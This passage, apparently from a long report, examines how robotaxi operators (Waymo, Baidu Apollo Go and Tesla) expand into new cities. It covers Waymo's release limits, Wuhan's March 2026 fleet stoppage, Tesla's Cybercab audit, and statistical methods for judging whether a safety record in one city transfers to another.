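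The Safety Board can also limit how a release goes into service. It can leave a condition such as denser fog out of the ODD, introduce the software in stages, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. Favarò and colleagues give an example of the last measure. A release has a single ODD for every city, which might include rain up to a certain intensity, but one city may get much heavier rain than another. Because the remaining risk then differs, the board can allow fewer miles in the wetter city. This is a sensible way to handle the local differences that developers are asked to consider under UL 4600. However, two cities with the same written ODD can be approved for quite different mileages, and Waymo does not publish how it divides the miles.

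No single criterion takes precedence, and Waymo does not combine the results into one number. The committee and the board judge them together. Favarò and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that nobody can yet calculate the total risk of such a complex system. They also note that single events have blocked or restricted past deployments, but they do not identify the events. However, a launch could go ahead with a weak result on one criterion, and nobody outside the company would know.

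### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check the results of these decisions. Waymo posts launch dates on its blog and service maps in its app, and it reports crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the data. California's permit process makes more documents public. Waymo's CPUC filings include the DMV's approval letter of 21 November 2025, with a statement and map of the approved ODD. The CPUC also publishes filings on Waymo's passenger safety plan.

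Waymo does not publish its reasoning for each launch. Favarò and colleagues leave out targets and benchmarks, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on which metrics to use. Some of Waymo's other papers explain how it sets particular targets, but the reports on each release, the mileage caps and the board's decisions are not public. A Waymo team separate from the people who run the tests writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer examines it. UL 4600 allows internal review, but residents of a city such as Denver have no independent assessment to rely on.

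### Shorter intervals between steps

In Phoenix, three years passed between Waymo's first passengers and its driverless service for the general public. Waymo started driving in Las Vegas and San Diego in November 2025, according to The Robot Report, and had public riders in both cities ten months later. That period would be longer if Waymo had tested in either city earlier.

The later steps became shorter too, as the dates in Waymo's posts show.

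| City | Driverless trips for staff | First invited riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | from late 2025 | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | from late 2025 | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | from late 2025 | February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego | from July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Tampa | from July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

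Waymo carried only invited riders for more than five months in Dallas and more than seven in San Antonio, but for six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. The timeline in Las Vegas is less clear. News reports in September described the service as open to the general public, but Waymo wrote on 21 October that it would still admit riders gradually before opening to everyone.

Waymo attributes the expansion to software that generalises. In *Safe, Routine, Ready*, it said that going driverless in a new city had once been a technical feat but was now routine. Generalisation is plausible for much of what a car encounters, since a red light works the same way in Tampa as in Phoenix. The harder cases are local, such as an unusual junction or a road that floods, and Waymo's short launch posts do not list the ones it found in each city.

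### Two changes at once

Waymo also changed the vehicle in some new cities. It launched in Denver and San Diego with only the Ojai, a van whose sixth-generation system has different sensors from the Jaguar's. Evidence that the Jaguar detects pedestrians does not automatically apply to the Ojai, for the same reason that replacing a pedestrian detector requires new evidence under UL 4600. If Ojais in San Diego braked hard more often than Jaguars in Los Angeles, that comparison could not show whether the van or the city caused the difference.

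Waymo had partly separated the two changes. Selected riders had been using Ojais in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles since 28 May, so engineers could compare Ojais in San Diego with those in Los Angeles. But AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported only about 300 Ojais in commercial service in August, less than a tenth of the fleet. Waymo had also been testing both vehicles in San Diego since the previous November.

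Denver is a harder case because it gets snow, which is rare in the Ojai's first three cities. The Los Angeles Times describes the van as better equipped for extreme weather than its predecessor, which may be why Waymo chose it for Denver. The company had been driving both vehicles in Detroit since November 2025, so it could have gathered winter evidence there with specialists aboard. But Waymo began carrying invited riders in Denver in September, so their first snow would come after the launch.

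### Launches ahead of local evidence

Public evidence lags behind this expansion. Waymo's September 2026 safety analysis covers 270 million driverless miles and reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The data end in June and include only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Four of the ten missing areas had not yet opened to the public when the data ended.

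Local officials have little power over robotaxi deployment. Some San Diego officials opposed the vehicles and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, pressed California for a greater say. A small initial service area is an advantage for safety, though other critics complain that new services cover only part of each city.

A rough calculation shows that six weeks without an injury crash in a new city would prove very little about safety there. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies a human rate of about one injury crash every 260,000 miles. If a new city had 50 vans and each drove 1,000 miles a week, about the average for Waymo's fleet, they would cover 300,000 miles in six weeks, the time between San Diego's first invited riders and its opening to everyone. Human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance,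 with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for a record without events, the vans would need nearly 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that they were safer than human drivers in that city, which would take about sixteen weeks. Dallas and Houston had that long with invited riders before they opened to everyone, but San Diego and Tampa did not. Serious injuries are much rarer, so a similar test for them would take a fleet of that size years. Waymo cannot wait that long in every city, so it has to rely on its record elsewhere and on simulation. But it could restore the longer period with invited riders and publish each city's crash record at the end, which would give residents some local evidence before the service opened to everyone.

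## Expansion by Baidu Apollo Go and by Tesla

Waymo follows much the same routine in each new city. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has instead grown through permits that city governments issue zone by zone. Tesla draws its own service areas in Texas and claims that its software can drive in a city without first having a detailed map of it.

### The stages of a Chinese permit

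Until 2022, Chinese rules required self-driving taxis to carry a safety operator who could take control in an emergency, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Wins Approval for China’s First Full Driverless Taxis*. The operator starts in the driver's seat and at the next stage moves to the front passenger seat and no longer drives. At the last stage, the operator leaves the car and supervises it remotely. Under trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023, a company may use remote operators only in a designated area and with the city government's consent, and it needs at least one for every three cars.

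Because the permits are local, a company can be at different stages in different cities. By August 2022 Baidu was allowed to run robotaxis with a safety officer aboard in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu Gets China’s First-Ever Permits to Offer Fully Driverless Taxi Services*. In Beijing it also offered free rides with the operator in the front passenger seat, according to *Baidu to operate fully driverless commercial robotaxi in Wuhan and Chongqing* (2022). That August, Wuhan and Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, became the first places in China to let Baidu charge fares with no staff in the car.

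According to Baidu's announcement, the Wuhan service covered 13 square kilometres of the city's Economic and Technological Development Zone, from 9 am to 5 pm. The Chongqing service covered 30 square kilometres, from 9:30 am to 4:30 pm. Each had five cars. Residents could use a map and a watch to check whether a car was within these limits, but they could not check Waymo's "light rain" limit this way.

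### Wuhan from 13 to 3,000 square kilometres

Baidu had tripled its Wuhan area to 130 square kilometres by January 2023, according to James (2023). Before that expansion, the area must already have grown since August, to about 43 square kilometres. Baidu added cars and evening hours at the same time, and Waymo later also made several changes at once in Denver and San Diego.

In August 2023 Apollo Go's Wuhan service reached the city's airport, 25 kilometres from the centre, and Chinese robotaxis drove from city streets onto highways for the first time. S&P Global reported that only invited users could make the trip at first and that the public would follow in September. On 27 February 2024 Apollo Go began driverless trips over two Yangtze bridges, and by March it ran around the clock in parts of the city (Cole, 2024). Jiemian's *Baidu’s robotaxis get Wuhan moving* put the service area at 1,100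 square kilometres and the fleet at 300 cars.

The area eventually reached 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That is about 230 times the original zone and more than three times the size of Waymo's Bay Area service in November 2026. Baidu's announcements of these steps focused on size and included little about evidence. Auto Futures' *Baidu Granted China's First-Ever Permits for Commercial Fully Driverless Ride-Hailing Services* (2022) mentions that the cars went through several stages of testing before the first driverless permits. Without the results of those tests, outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence increased as the service area expanded.

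Baidu (2025) reported that by November 2025 all of Apollo Go's operations in mainland China were fully driverless, in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Haikou. According to China Daily, Apollo Go provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

### The stoppage of 31 March 2026

Wuhan police started receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and the police attributed this to a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers waited for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police reported no injuries.

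Passengers' experiences of asking for help varied widely. In an account relayed by FintecDaily, one man saw a message on the screen promising staff within about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and told him he could get out. The door opened normally. Another passenger, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), pressed the button several times but was cut off each time. He needed more than twenty calls to reach customer service, and the rescue staff were slow to arrive.

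The most likely explanation of the stoppage is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that made them stop where they were. This explanation comes from 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, which also reports several rear-end collisions by drivers who failed to avoid the stationary cars. The article does not identify its source for the cause, and neither Baidu nor the government had published a cause as of late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

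If this explanation is right, the cars failed well inside the limits that Baidu had advertised, in an approved city during approved hours. The connection to the servers is one of the operating conditions on Koopman and Fratrik's list, but Baidu's public descriptions of its service areas give no limit for it. Baidu may have covered it in documents shown only to the authorities, but either way the fallback did not suit the circumstances. As with a snowfall that halts a whole fleet, the trouble came from the number of cars that stopped at once, some of them on elevated roads with nowhere to pull over.

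Remote staff could not have made up for this. At the ministry's minimum ratio, 34 operators would oversee a hundred cars. That may be enough on a normal evening, when a few cars call at a time, but here a hundred cars needed help at once. If the connection had also failed, no number of operators could have guided the cars away.

China's draft mandatory standard on the safety of automated driving, which its drafters completed on 16 June, addresses this weakness. According to 数智研究社, it requires the car to respond reasonably with its own on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This is a better requirement than a higher staffing ratio because it removes the shared point of failure. Engineers can also test it by cutting the connection on a closed elevated road and seeing where the car ends up.

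Baidu's headline safety figure counts airbag deployments, so it does not capture events of this kind, such as a car blocking a bridge for two hours. Baidu (2026) reported in August that its driverless cars had averaged about one airbag deployment every 14.4 million kilometres up to the end of June. That comes to roughly 17 deployments over some 240 million driverless kilometres. A low rate over such a distance is useful evidence about serious collisions, although Baidu did not break it down by city. A safety case for Wuhan would also need a safety performance indicator for stoppages, such as the largest number of cars that stop in traffic within the same ten minutes.

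### The suspension and the partial return

On 1 April Baidu's customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. The next day the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings.

After the Baidu outage, three national agencies met in April with officials from cities that had robotaxis and told them to review their own programmes, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which carried a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The authorities also stopped issuing permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the report. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said that their existing services were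 running normally.

The authorities had frozen every company's expansion but suspended only Baidu's service, and only in Wuhan. That is a sensible response to an unexplained fault, because other companies' cars might share it. But regulators had previously frozen permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A freeze in China therefore doesn't always mean regulators have found a safety problem, and lifting one doesn't prove that a company has fixed a fault.

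The industry review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. Momenta, another Chinese developer, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had just amended its rules to make entry easier and explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. In Wuhan, residents filmed Apollo Go cars back on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside. Baidu had returned at least some of its cars to an earlier stage of the permit sequence.

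By 3 August people could hail cars again in three districts: Hanyang, Caidian and the Economic and Technological Development Zone, where Baidu had started with five cars in 2022. FintecDaily reported that users in the development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without finding a car. Industry analysts told the publication that the cars were keeping to simpler suburban roads and avoiding the crowded centre. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage or the changes it had made. Wuhan's officials may have seen both, but residents could not tell why they had let the cars return.

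Apollo Go kept growing elsewhere. Baidu (2026) reported in November that driverless rides in Shenzhen had risen by about 170 per cent in one quarter, making the city one of its largest markets. Baidu did not mention Wuhan in its robotaxi results or give a total for rides, which had been 3.1 million a year earlier. The fleet drove about 34 million kilometres in the quarter, or a little over 11 million a month. This was slightly below its average between November 2025 and August 2026, so the new cities had not increased the total distance driven per month.

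### Hong Kong and the Gulf

Baidu has moved much faster in Abu Dhabi than in Hong Kong. Abu Dhabi granted it permits for a driverless commercial service in 2025. In Hong Kong, Baidu extended its test zone to Kowloon and Kwun Tong that year, but a year later it was still only testing, and its fully driverless tests took place on the airport island.

Dubai moved fastest. Baidu received a permit to test there without a safety driver in January 2026. On 30 March the emirate's transport authority announced commercial operations in the Umm Suqeim and Jumeirah districts, with 100 cars shared between Apollo Go and WeRide, according to Khaleej Times' *Uber launches Baidu's driverless Apollo Go taxis in Dubai; how to book* (2026). The Wuhan fleet stopped the following night, but the Dubai service continued and became available through Uber on 20 August. By November Baidu had enlarged its area and doubled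 its fleet there.

Whether the Wuhan fault could recur in Dubai depends on how much the two services share, such as servers, software and the rule for when a car stops. Baidu has not published the cause, so passengers in Dubai cannot find out. Dubai's authorities may have asked Baidu about it privately.

Dubai's published totals are another reason to interpret kilometre counts carefully. Between the launch and mid-August, robotaxis there covered more than 4 million kilometres and made 7,613 passenger trips, or about 525 kilometres per trip, in a service confined to two coastal districts. Either the cars drove mostly without passengers or the two totals count different things. Driving without passengers gives evidence about traffic, but not about how passengers board, leave or react when a car stops.

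### Tesla in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin to invited riders on 22 June 2025, with a small fleet of Model Y cars. An employee the company called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. Chinese cities also place a monitor in that seat during the middle stage of their permits, but Tesla chose this itself, since Texas did not require a permit for driverless taxis at the time.

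Tesla redrew its service area several times that year. People who measured the map in its app put the area at about 20 square miles at launch and more than 240 by the end of October. In September Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat for trips on freeways, a new type of road for the service that it supervised more closely. In January 2026 it began carrying some Austin passengers with no monitor in the car, but most of its cars there still had one. Some of its Model Ys were still running with monitors in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026).

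The size of the map is therefore a poor measure of how far Tesla's automated driving system has progressed. The same 240 square miles can contain cars with a person ready to intervene and cars without one, and the app's map shows passengers a single area. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which opened in July 2025, had an employee at the wheel because the company lacked California's permits for driverless cars. A list of Tesla's cities would include both the Bay Area and Austin, although the Bay Area service offers no driverless rides.

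Tesla's early crash figures are hard to interpret. By autumn 2025 the company had reported seven crashes involving its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA and said the cars had covered more than 250,000 miles, or about one crash every 36,000 miles. NHTSA's rules also cover minor collisions, including some in which another driver hits a stationary car. The safety monitors may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused. By the benchmark in Waymo's safety analysis, human drivers would have had only about one injury crash over the same distance, so the mileage was far too short to compare injury rates.

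Tesla marked the written descriptions of those crashes as confidential business information, which kept them out of NHTSA's public data. Readers could see each crash's date and broad type, but not what the car had been doing. Waymo's reports include the descriptions. Tesla also did not publish how often its monitors stepped in. Waymo uses its own takeovers to predict how often its cars would crash with nobody aboard, and outsiders would need Tesla's takeover data to do the same for Tesla's cars.

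### The case for driving without city maps

Many robotaxi companies rely on high-definition maps, which record lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic signals to within a few centimetres. The car compares its sensor readings with the map, so it has the location of each signal before the signal comes into view. Tesla does not use such maps. Its cars work out the road layout from their cameras as they drive, and use an ordinary navigation map to choose a route. Tesla trains the software on video from its customers' cars, which drive in far more places than any robotaxi fleet.

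On this view, most situations in a new city resemble ones the software has already encountered. People can drive in unfamiliar cities without surveying them first, so the necessary information must be visible from the road. A company that needs no detailed map also saves the time of making one and avoids the risk of relying on it after the streets have changed. If the training video includes horizontal signals or odd junctions from elsewhere, the software may also handle a local peculiarity that a team in one city would not have thought to list.

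The argument is reasonable support for a claim about competence, but much weaker support for a claim that the cars are safe with nobody aboard. Customers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving software must supervise it and take over when it errs, so their miles show how the software and a driver perform together. To know how the software would perform alone, Tesla has to count the takeovers and estimate what each one prevented, city by city if the errors vary by location.

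Tesla's taxis probably do depend on local knowledge to some extent. Suppose that the software mishandles one junction in a thousand in a city with ten thousand junctions. A customer who drives the same route to work may never cross one of the ten bad junctions, but a fleet of taxis will cross them every day. Before the Austin launch, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the cars would avoid any junction that the company was not confident they could handle. A list of junctions to avoid is local knowledge, and somebody has to gather it by driving there, even if the cars never load a high-definition map.

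A detailed map also lets the car check what its cameras detect. If the map shows a stop sign and the cameras detect none, perhaps because a lorry is parked in front of it, the car can slow down. A car that depends on its cameras alone cannot make this check. Maps are sometimes wrong, as Tesla can point out, and a car needs to drive safely when they are, but a car can have a map and still be able to drive without it.

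If the same software drives everywhere, a fault in how it reads traffic lights is present everywhere too. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and steered into the wrong lane. The investigation is this broad because Tesla claims that one system can drive everywhere. The cars under investigation had drivers, so the findings would not transfer directly to the robotaxis.

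Tesla could settle much of this dispute with data it presumably already has. If monitors in a second city had to intervene no more often in the first weeks than monitors in Austin did after a year, the software would have generalised in the sense that matters to passengers.

### The Cybercab and the federal audit

Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A day later, NHTSA was evaluating the rollout, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

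American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and need no approval before sale. Those standards were written when every car had a driver, and they require manual controls. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab is exempt from those requirements, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. NHTSA had already started to revise the standards, with eight sets of rule changes under way on matters such as brake pedals and mirrors, but the old standards stay in force until it finishes.

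NHTSA's investigation is an audit query, a demand for the technical basis of a certification, and does not imply that the car breaks any rule. According to Abraham (2026) in *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*, the agency wants to know what data and processes Tesla relied on, and whether Tesla decided for itself that some requirements do not apply to an automated vehicle. Tesla had until 30 October to reply.

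The audit does not cover whether the cars can handle the streets and weather of Austin. A ruling in Tesla's favour would establish that the Cybercab is a lawful vehicle, but it would not strengthen the evidence for the car's operational design domain. Yet Tesla's executives spoke in October as though approvals were the main remaining obstacle. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, told analysts that the company wanted all the regulatory approvals in place so that it could deploy Cybercabs as fast as it built them. He planned to start in Dallas in November.

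Tesla also hoped to sell the first Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026, although Musk expected the company to own most of them. Private sales would change how Tesla restricts where and when the cars drive. A taxi company can stop sending its cars onto a road or out in weather that it no longer trusts them to handle, but Tesla would have to limit privately owned cars through software and explain to owners why their car no longer makes a trip it made the week before.

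### Drawing the boundary and moving it back

Apollo Go's first Wuhan service had a legal boundary, with the zone, hours and number of cars set in advance. Tesla's boundary in Austin was a line in its own app, together with an unpublished list of junctions to avoid. The legal boundary is better for residents because they can hold the company and the city to it. But an official who approves a zone may come to treat the map as the whole domain, even though street maps leave out conditions like the one that began the March stoppage.

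Permits did not keep expansion in Wuhan slow either. Baidu's area there grew tenfold in about five months, from 13 to 130 square kilometres, while Tesla's Austin area grew about twelvefold in four. How much a prior approval requirement helps depends on the evidence the approving body demands, and neither the Wuhan authorities nor Tesla made such evidence public.

China's system was far stronger than the American one once something had gone wrong. Wuhan's service stopped within a day, stayed shut for four months and then resumed in three outer districts. In Texas in 2025, it was largely up to Tesla whether to shrink its service area or bring back its safety monitors. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect or a breach of the safety standards, but this power, though strong against faulty vehicles, is poorly suited to cars that perform badly in a particular city.

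Tesla also can't put a human driver back in a Cybercab, because the car has no steering wheel. Apollo Go had safety drivers in some of its cars when it returned to Wuhan, and Tesla moved its monitors behind the wheel when it took its Model Ys onto freeways in 2025. If Tesla lost confidence in the Cybercab on a certain kind of road, it could keep Cybercabs off that road or send a Model Y instead, so it would be wise to keep enough Model Ys in each city to replace them.

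## Whether a safety record in one city counts in the next

Tesla's case for driving without city maps and Waymo's rapid expansion to new cities in 2026 both rest on the assumption that software that drives safely in one city will do so in the next. Waymo has published the best data for testing this assumption, with mileage and crash rates for each of five areas. Other operators publish few mileage figures or none.

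### Crash rates in five areas

Waymo's safety analysis covers rider-only miles, driven on public roads with no human driver in the car. It compares the crashes in the reports that NHTSA requires with a human benchmark, which combines police crash records and traffic volumes from the same counties and leaves out freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

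The table shows results up to June 2026 for crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The 95 per cent intervals are based on the number of crashes implied by Waymo's rates and mileage, which ranges from 7 in Atlanta to 58 in Los Angeles.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.74 | 1.95 | 71% |
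| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.87 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.66–1.12 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.67 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human rates vary far more between cities than Waymo's do. San Francisco's human benchmark is more than three times that of Phoenix, while Waymo's highest rate, in Los Angeles, is only about 1.7 times its lowest, in Austin. If Waymo's cars had the same true rate everywhere, chance would produce differences between their rates at least this large about 18 per cent of the time.

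An operator's crash rate elsewhere is a better guide for officials in a new city than its overall percentage reduction, which depends heavily on the local benchmark. In Los Angeles, the combined crash rate from the other four areas would have predicted about 41 injury crashes. Their combined reduction of 85 per cent, applied to the Los Angeles benchmark, would have predicted about 24. Waymo had 58. Chance might explain the gap between 41 and 58, since Los Angeles was the worst of the five areas, but not the gap between 24 and 58.

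The benchmark is open to dispute. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently checked Waymo's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (interval 0.25 to 0.40).

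Teoh and colleagues' results by city look quite different from Waymo's. The crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. Part of the difference from Waymo's results comes from counting all police-reportable crashes instead of only those with injuries. Much of the rest comes from the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate at 1.27 crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure. They used the whole urbanised area and made no adjustment for unreported crashes or for the streets that Waymo's cars use. Waymo's weighting for those streets is reasonable for a taxi fleet that works mostly in busy districts, but it depends on a model that has to fit each new city.

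In Austin the IIHS study found a crash rate slightly above that of human drivers, but it was based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later figures for Austin, over 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The early sample was too small to justify alarm, and even zero crashes over the same distance would have been little reassurance.

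### What a clean record proves

Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it has had none there. A fleet whose true crash rate is above zero can also have none by chance. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of none in *n* million miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. This gives the rule of thumb that, after *n* million miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

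For Atlanta, dividing 3 by 8.6 million miles gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet exactly as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of recording no such crashes over that distance. The evidence on injuries of any kind is much stronger, since even the upper end of Atlanta's interval is about a quarter of the human rate.

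The best-known use of this arithmetic is the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule an operator would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars did better. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to that, but they span five areas and several software versions, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to analyse deaths separately.

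The fleet of fifty vans imagined earlier would need more than a century to drive 275 million miles in a new city, so the operator could not get this proof from that city alone. It has to decide how much its miles from elsewhere count.

### Counting old miles at a discount

One way to combine the two records is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. Suppose a fleet has had 80 events in 100 million miles in its old city, and none in its first million miles in a new one. If the old record counts at 10 per cent, it becomes 8 events in 10 million miles. Adding the new million gives 8 events in 11 million miles, or 0.73 per million.

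The table works this out for three weights. The last column supposes that the new city had three events in its first million miles.

| Weight on old miles | Old record counts as | Rate after no new events | Rate after three new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 events in 1 million miles | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 8 events in 10 million miles | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 80 events in 100 million miles | 0.79 | 0.82 |

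If the old city's record is counted at full weight, it can hide a worse record in the new one. Three events in a million miles in the new city is almost four times the old rate, and if the new city were as safe as the old, three or more would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. Yet the combined estimate rises only from 0.80 to 0.82 events per million miles.

Giving little weight to miles from the old city can make the estimate less cautious. After a clean first million miles in the new city, counting the old miles at 1 per cent halves the estimated rate, because the short new record then counts as much as the long old one. It also makes the estimate far less certain, since a clean million miles alone is consistent with a rate of up to 3 per million. An operator should therefore look at the upper end of the range as well as the middle.

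Someone has to set the weight given to another city's safety record, because the arithmetic does not supply it. They can use judgement, as a regulator does when deciding whether to accept miles from another state, or estimate the weight from how much results have differed between cities in the past.

### How a local danger hides in an average

A single weight also treats every mile in the new city alike. Suppose instead that its ordinary streets are as safe as the old city's, at 0.8 events per million miles, but that the cars drive 0.5 per cent of their miles in a condition the old city lacks, such as flash flooding, where they have 50 events per million miles. That condition adds 0.005 × 50, or 0.25 events per million miles, which raises the overall rate by almost a third.

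In the first million miles, the cars drive 5,000 miles in the dangerous condition and would have an average of 0.25 events there. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent. After ten million miles it is still 8 per cent. An operator that watched only the overall rate would need nearly 90 million miles to tell 1.05 from 0.80 reliably. The chance of missing the danger could be higher in practice because bad weather is seasonal, and a fleet that started service at the beginning of a dry season might drive its first million miles without meeting the condition at all.

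Counting events by condition is much quicker. If flooded streets were no more dangerous than ordinary ones, the chance of an event in 5,000 miles on them would be about 0.4 per cent, so a single event there would be a good reason to stop driving in floods until engineers had investigated it. But the operator can only do this if it has recorded which miles involved floodwater, and it will not have done that if floodwater is missing from its list of conditions.

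### Estimating the discount from several cities

Insurers must quote a premium for a fleet in a city where it has not yet driven, so they have to decide how much weight to give its record elsewhere. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (June 2026), Jang tried to estimate these weights from Waymo's data.

Actuaries estimate a city's rate as *Z* times its own recorded rate plus (1 − *Z*) times the average of all cities, where *Z* is the credibility of the city's record. In the classical formula, *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of driving in the city. *K* is small when cities truly differ from one another and large when their results mostly fluctuate by chance.

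Jang counted 648 crashes that Waymo reported from June 2025 to April 2026 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The count includes minor bumps, so the average of 5.59 crashes per million miles is far above the injury rates. Phoenix had the most miles and a credibility of 0.46, and the formula moved its rate towards the average, from 2.90 to 4.37. Austin had the fewest miles and a credibility of only 0.12, so its rate moved from 10.15 to 6.12.

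The full model also gives more weight to cities that more closely resemble the new one. To measure resemblance, Jang divided seven cities, the four above plus Miami, Boston and Denver, into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across. For each hexagon he collected data on roads, junctions, population, commuting, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network learned to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. Jang used these positions to calculate how alike any two cities are, on a scale up to 1. Other terms in the model account for the software version, rain, fog, night driving and the mix of roads.

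| New city | Most similar city | Similarity | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |

The predictions are too low to use as they stand. All three are far below the 5.59 that Waymo's cars averaged in the existing cities, probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the software version. One version accounts for about 99 per cent of the crashes, and its estimated effect is to multiply the crash rate by about six. Including it would raise the predictions to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver. Jang also presents three crashes in the first million miles as a bad start for a new city, although that would match Phoenix, the best of the four existing cities.

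Even with this correction, the intervals would be very wide. Miami's upper limit is about 250 times its lower one, so an insurer could learn little from the model except that Miami might be much better or much worse than San Francisco.

Jang tested the model by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Assuming one rate for all cities gave a total score of −133, where a score closer to zero is better. Allowing the cities to differ, but treating them as interchangeable, scored −28, and adding the learned similarity scored −30, which is no better. In Jang's simulations, it took about twelve cities to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. The simulations assume that the learned similarity is correct. Waymo now serves fifteen areas, so someone could run the test properly if Waymo published the miles for each.

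Jang's study may overstate the differences between cities. Jang had no monthly mileage by city, so he split the total by each city's share of Waymo's miles up to December 2025. But over the next six months Waymo's Austin total almost doubled from 10.7 million miles, and Phoenix supplied about 26 per cent of the four cities' new miles, compared with 40 per cent of the earlier total. Dividing the study's miles in these later proportions would give city rates of about 4.5 to 7.0 per million miles, instead of 2.9 to 10.2. The true range probably lies between the two. Chance alone would not explain even the narrower range, but with that range the case against carrying a single rate from city to city would be much weaker.

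A more basic problem is that the model cannot draw on experience that no city has. Its interval is narrowest for Denver because Denver's streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix, but none of its inputs measures snow. Waymo says the areas in its own analysis have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow.

### Moving the driving software without adapting it

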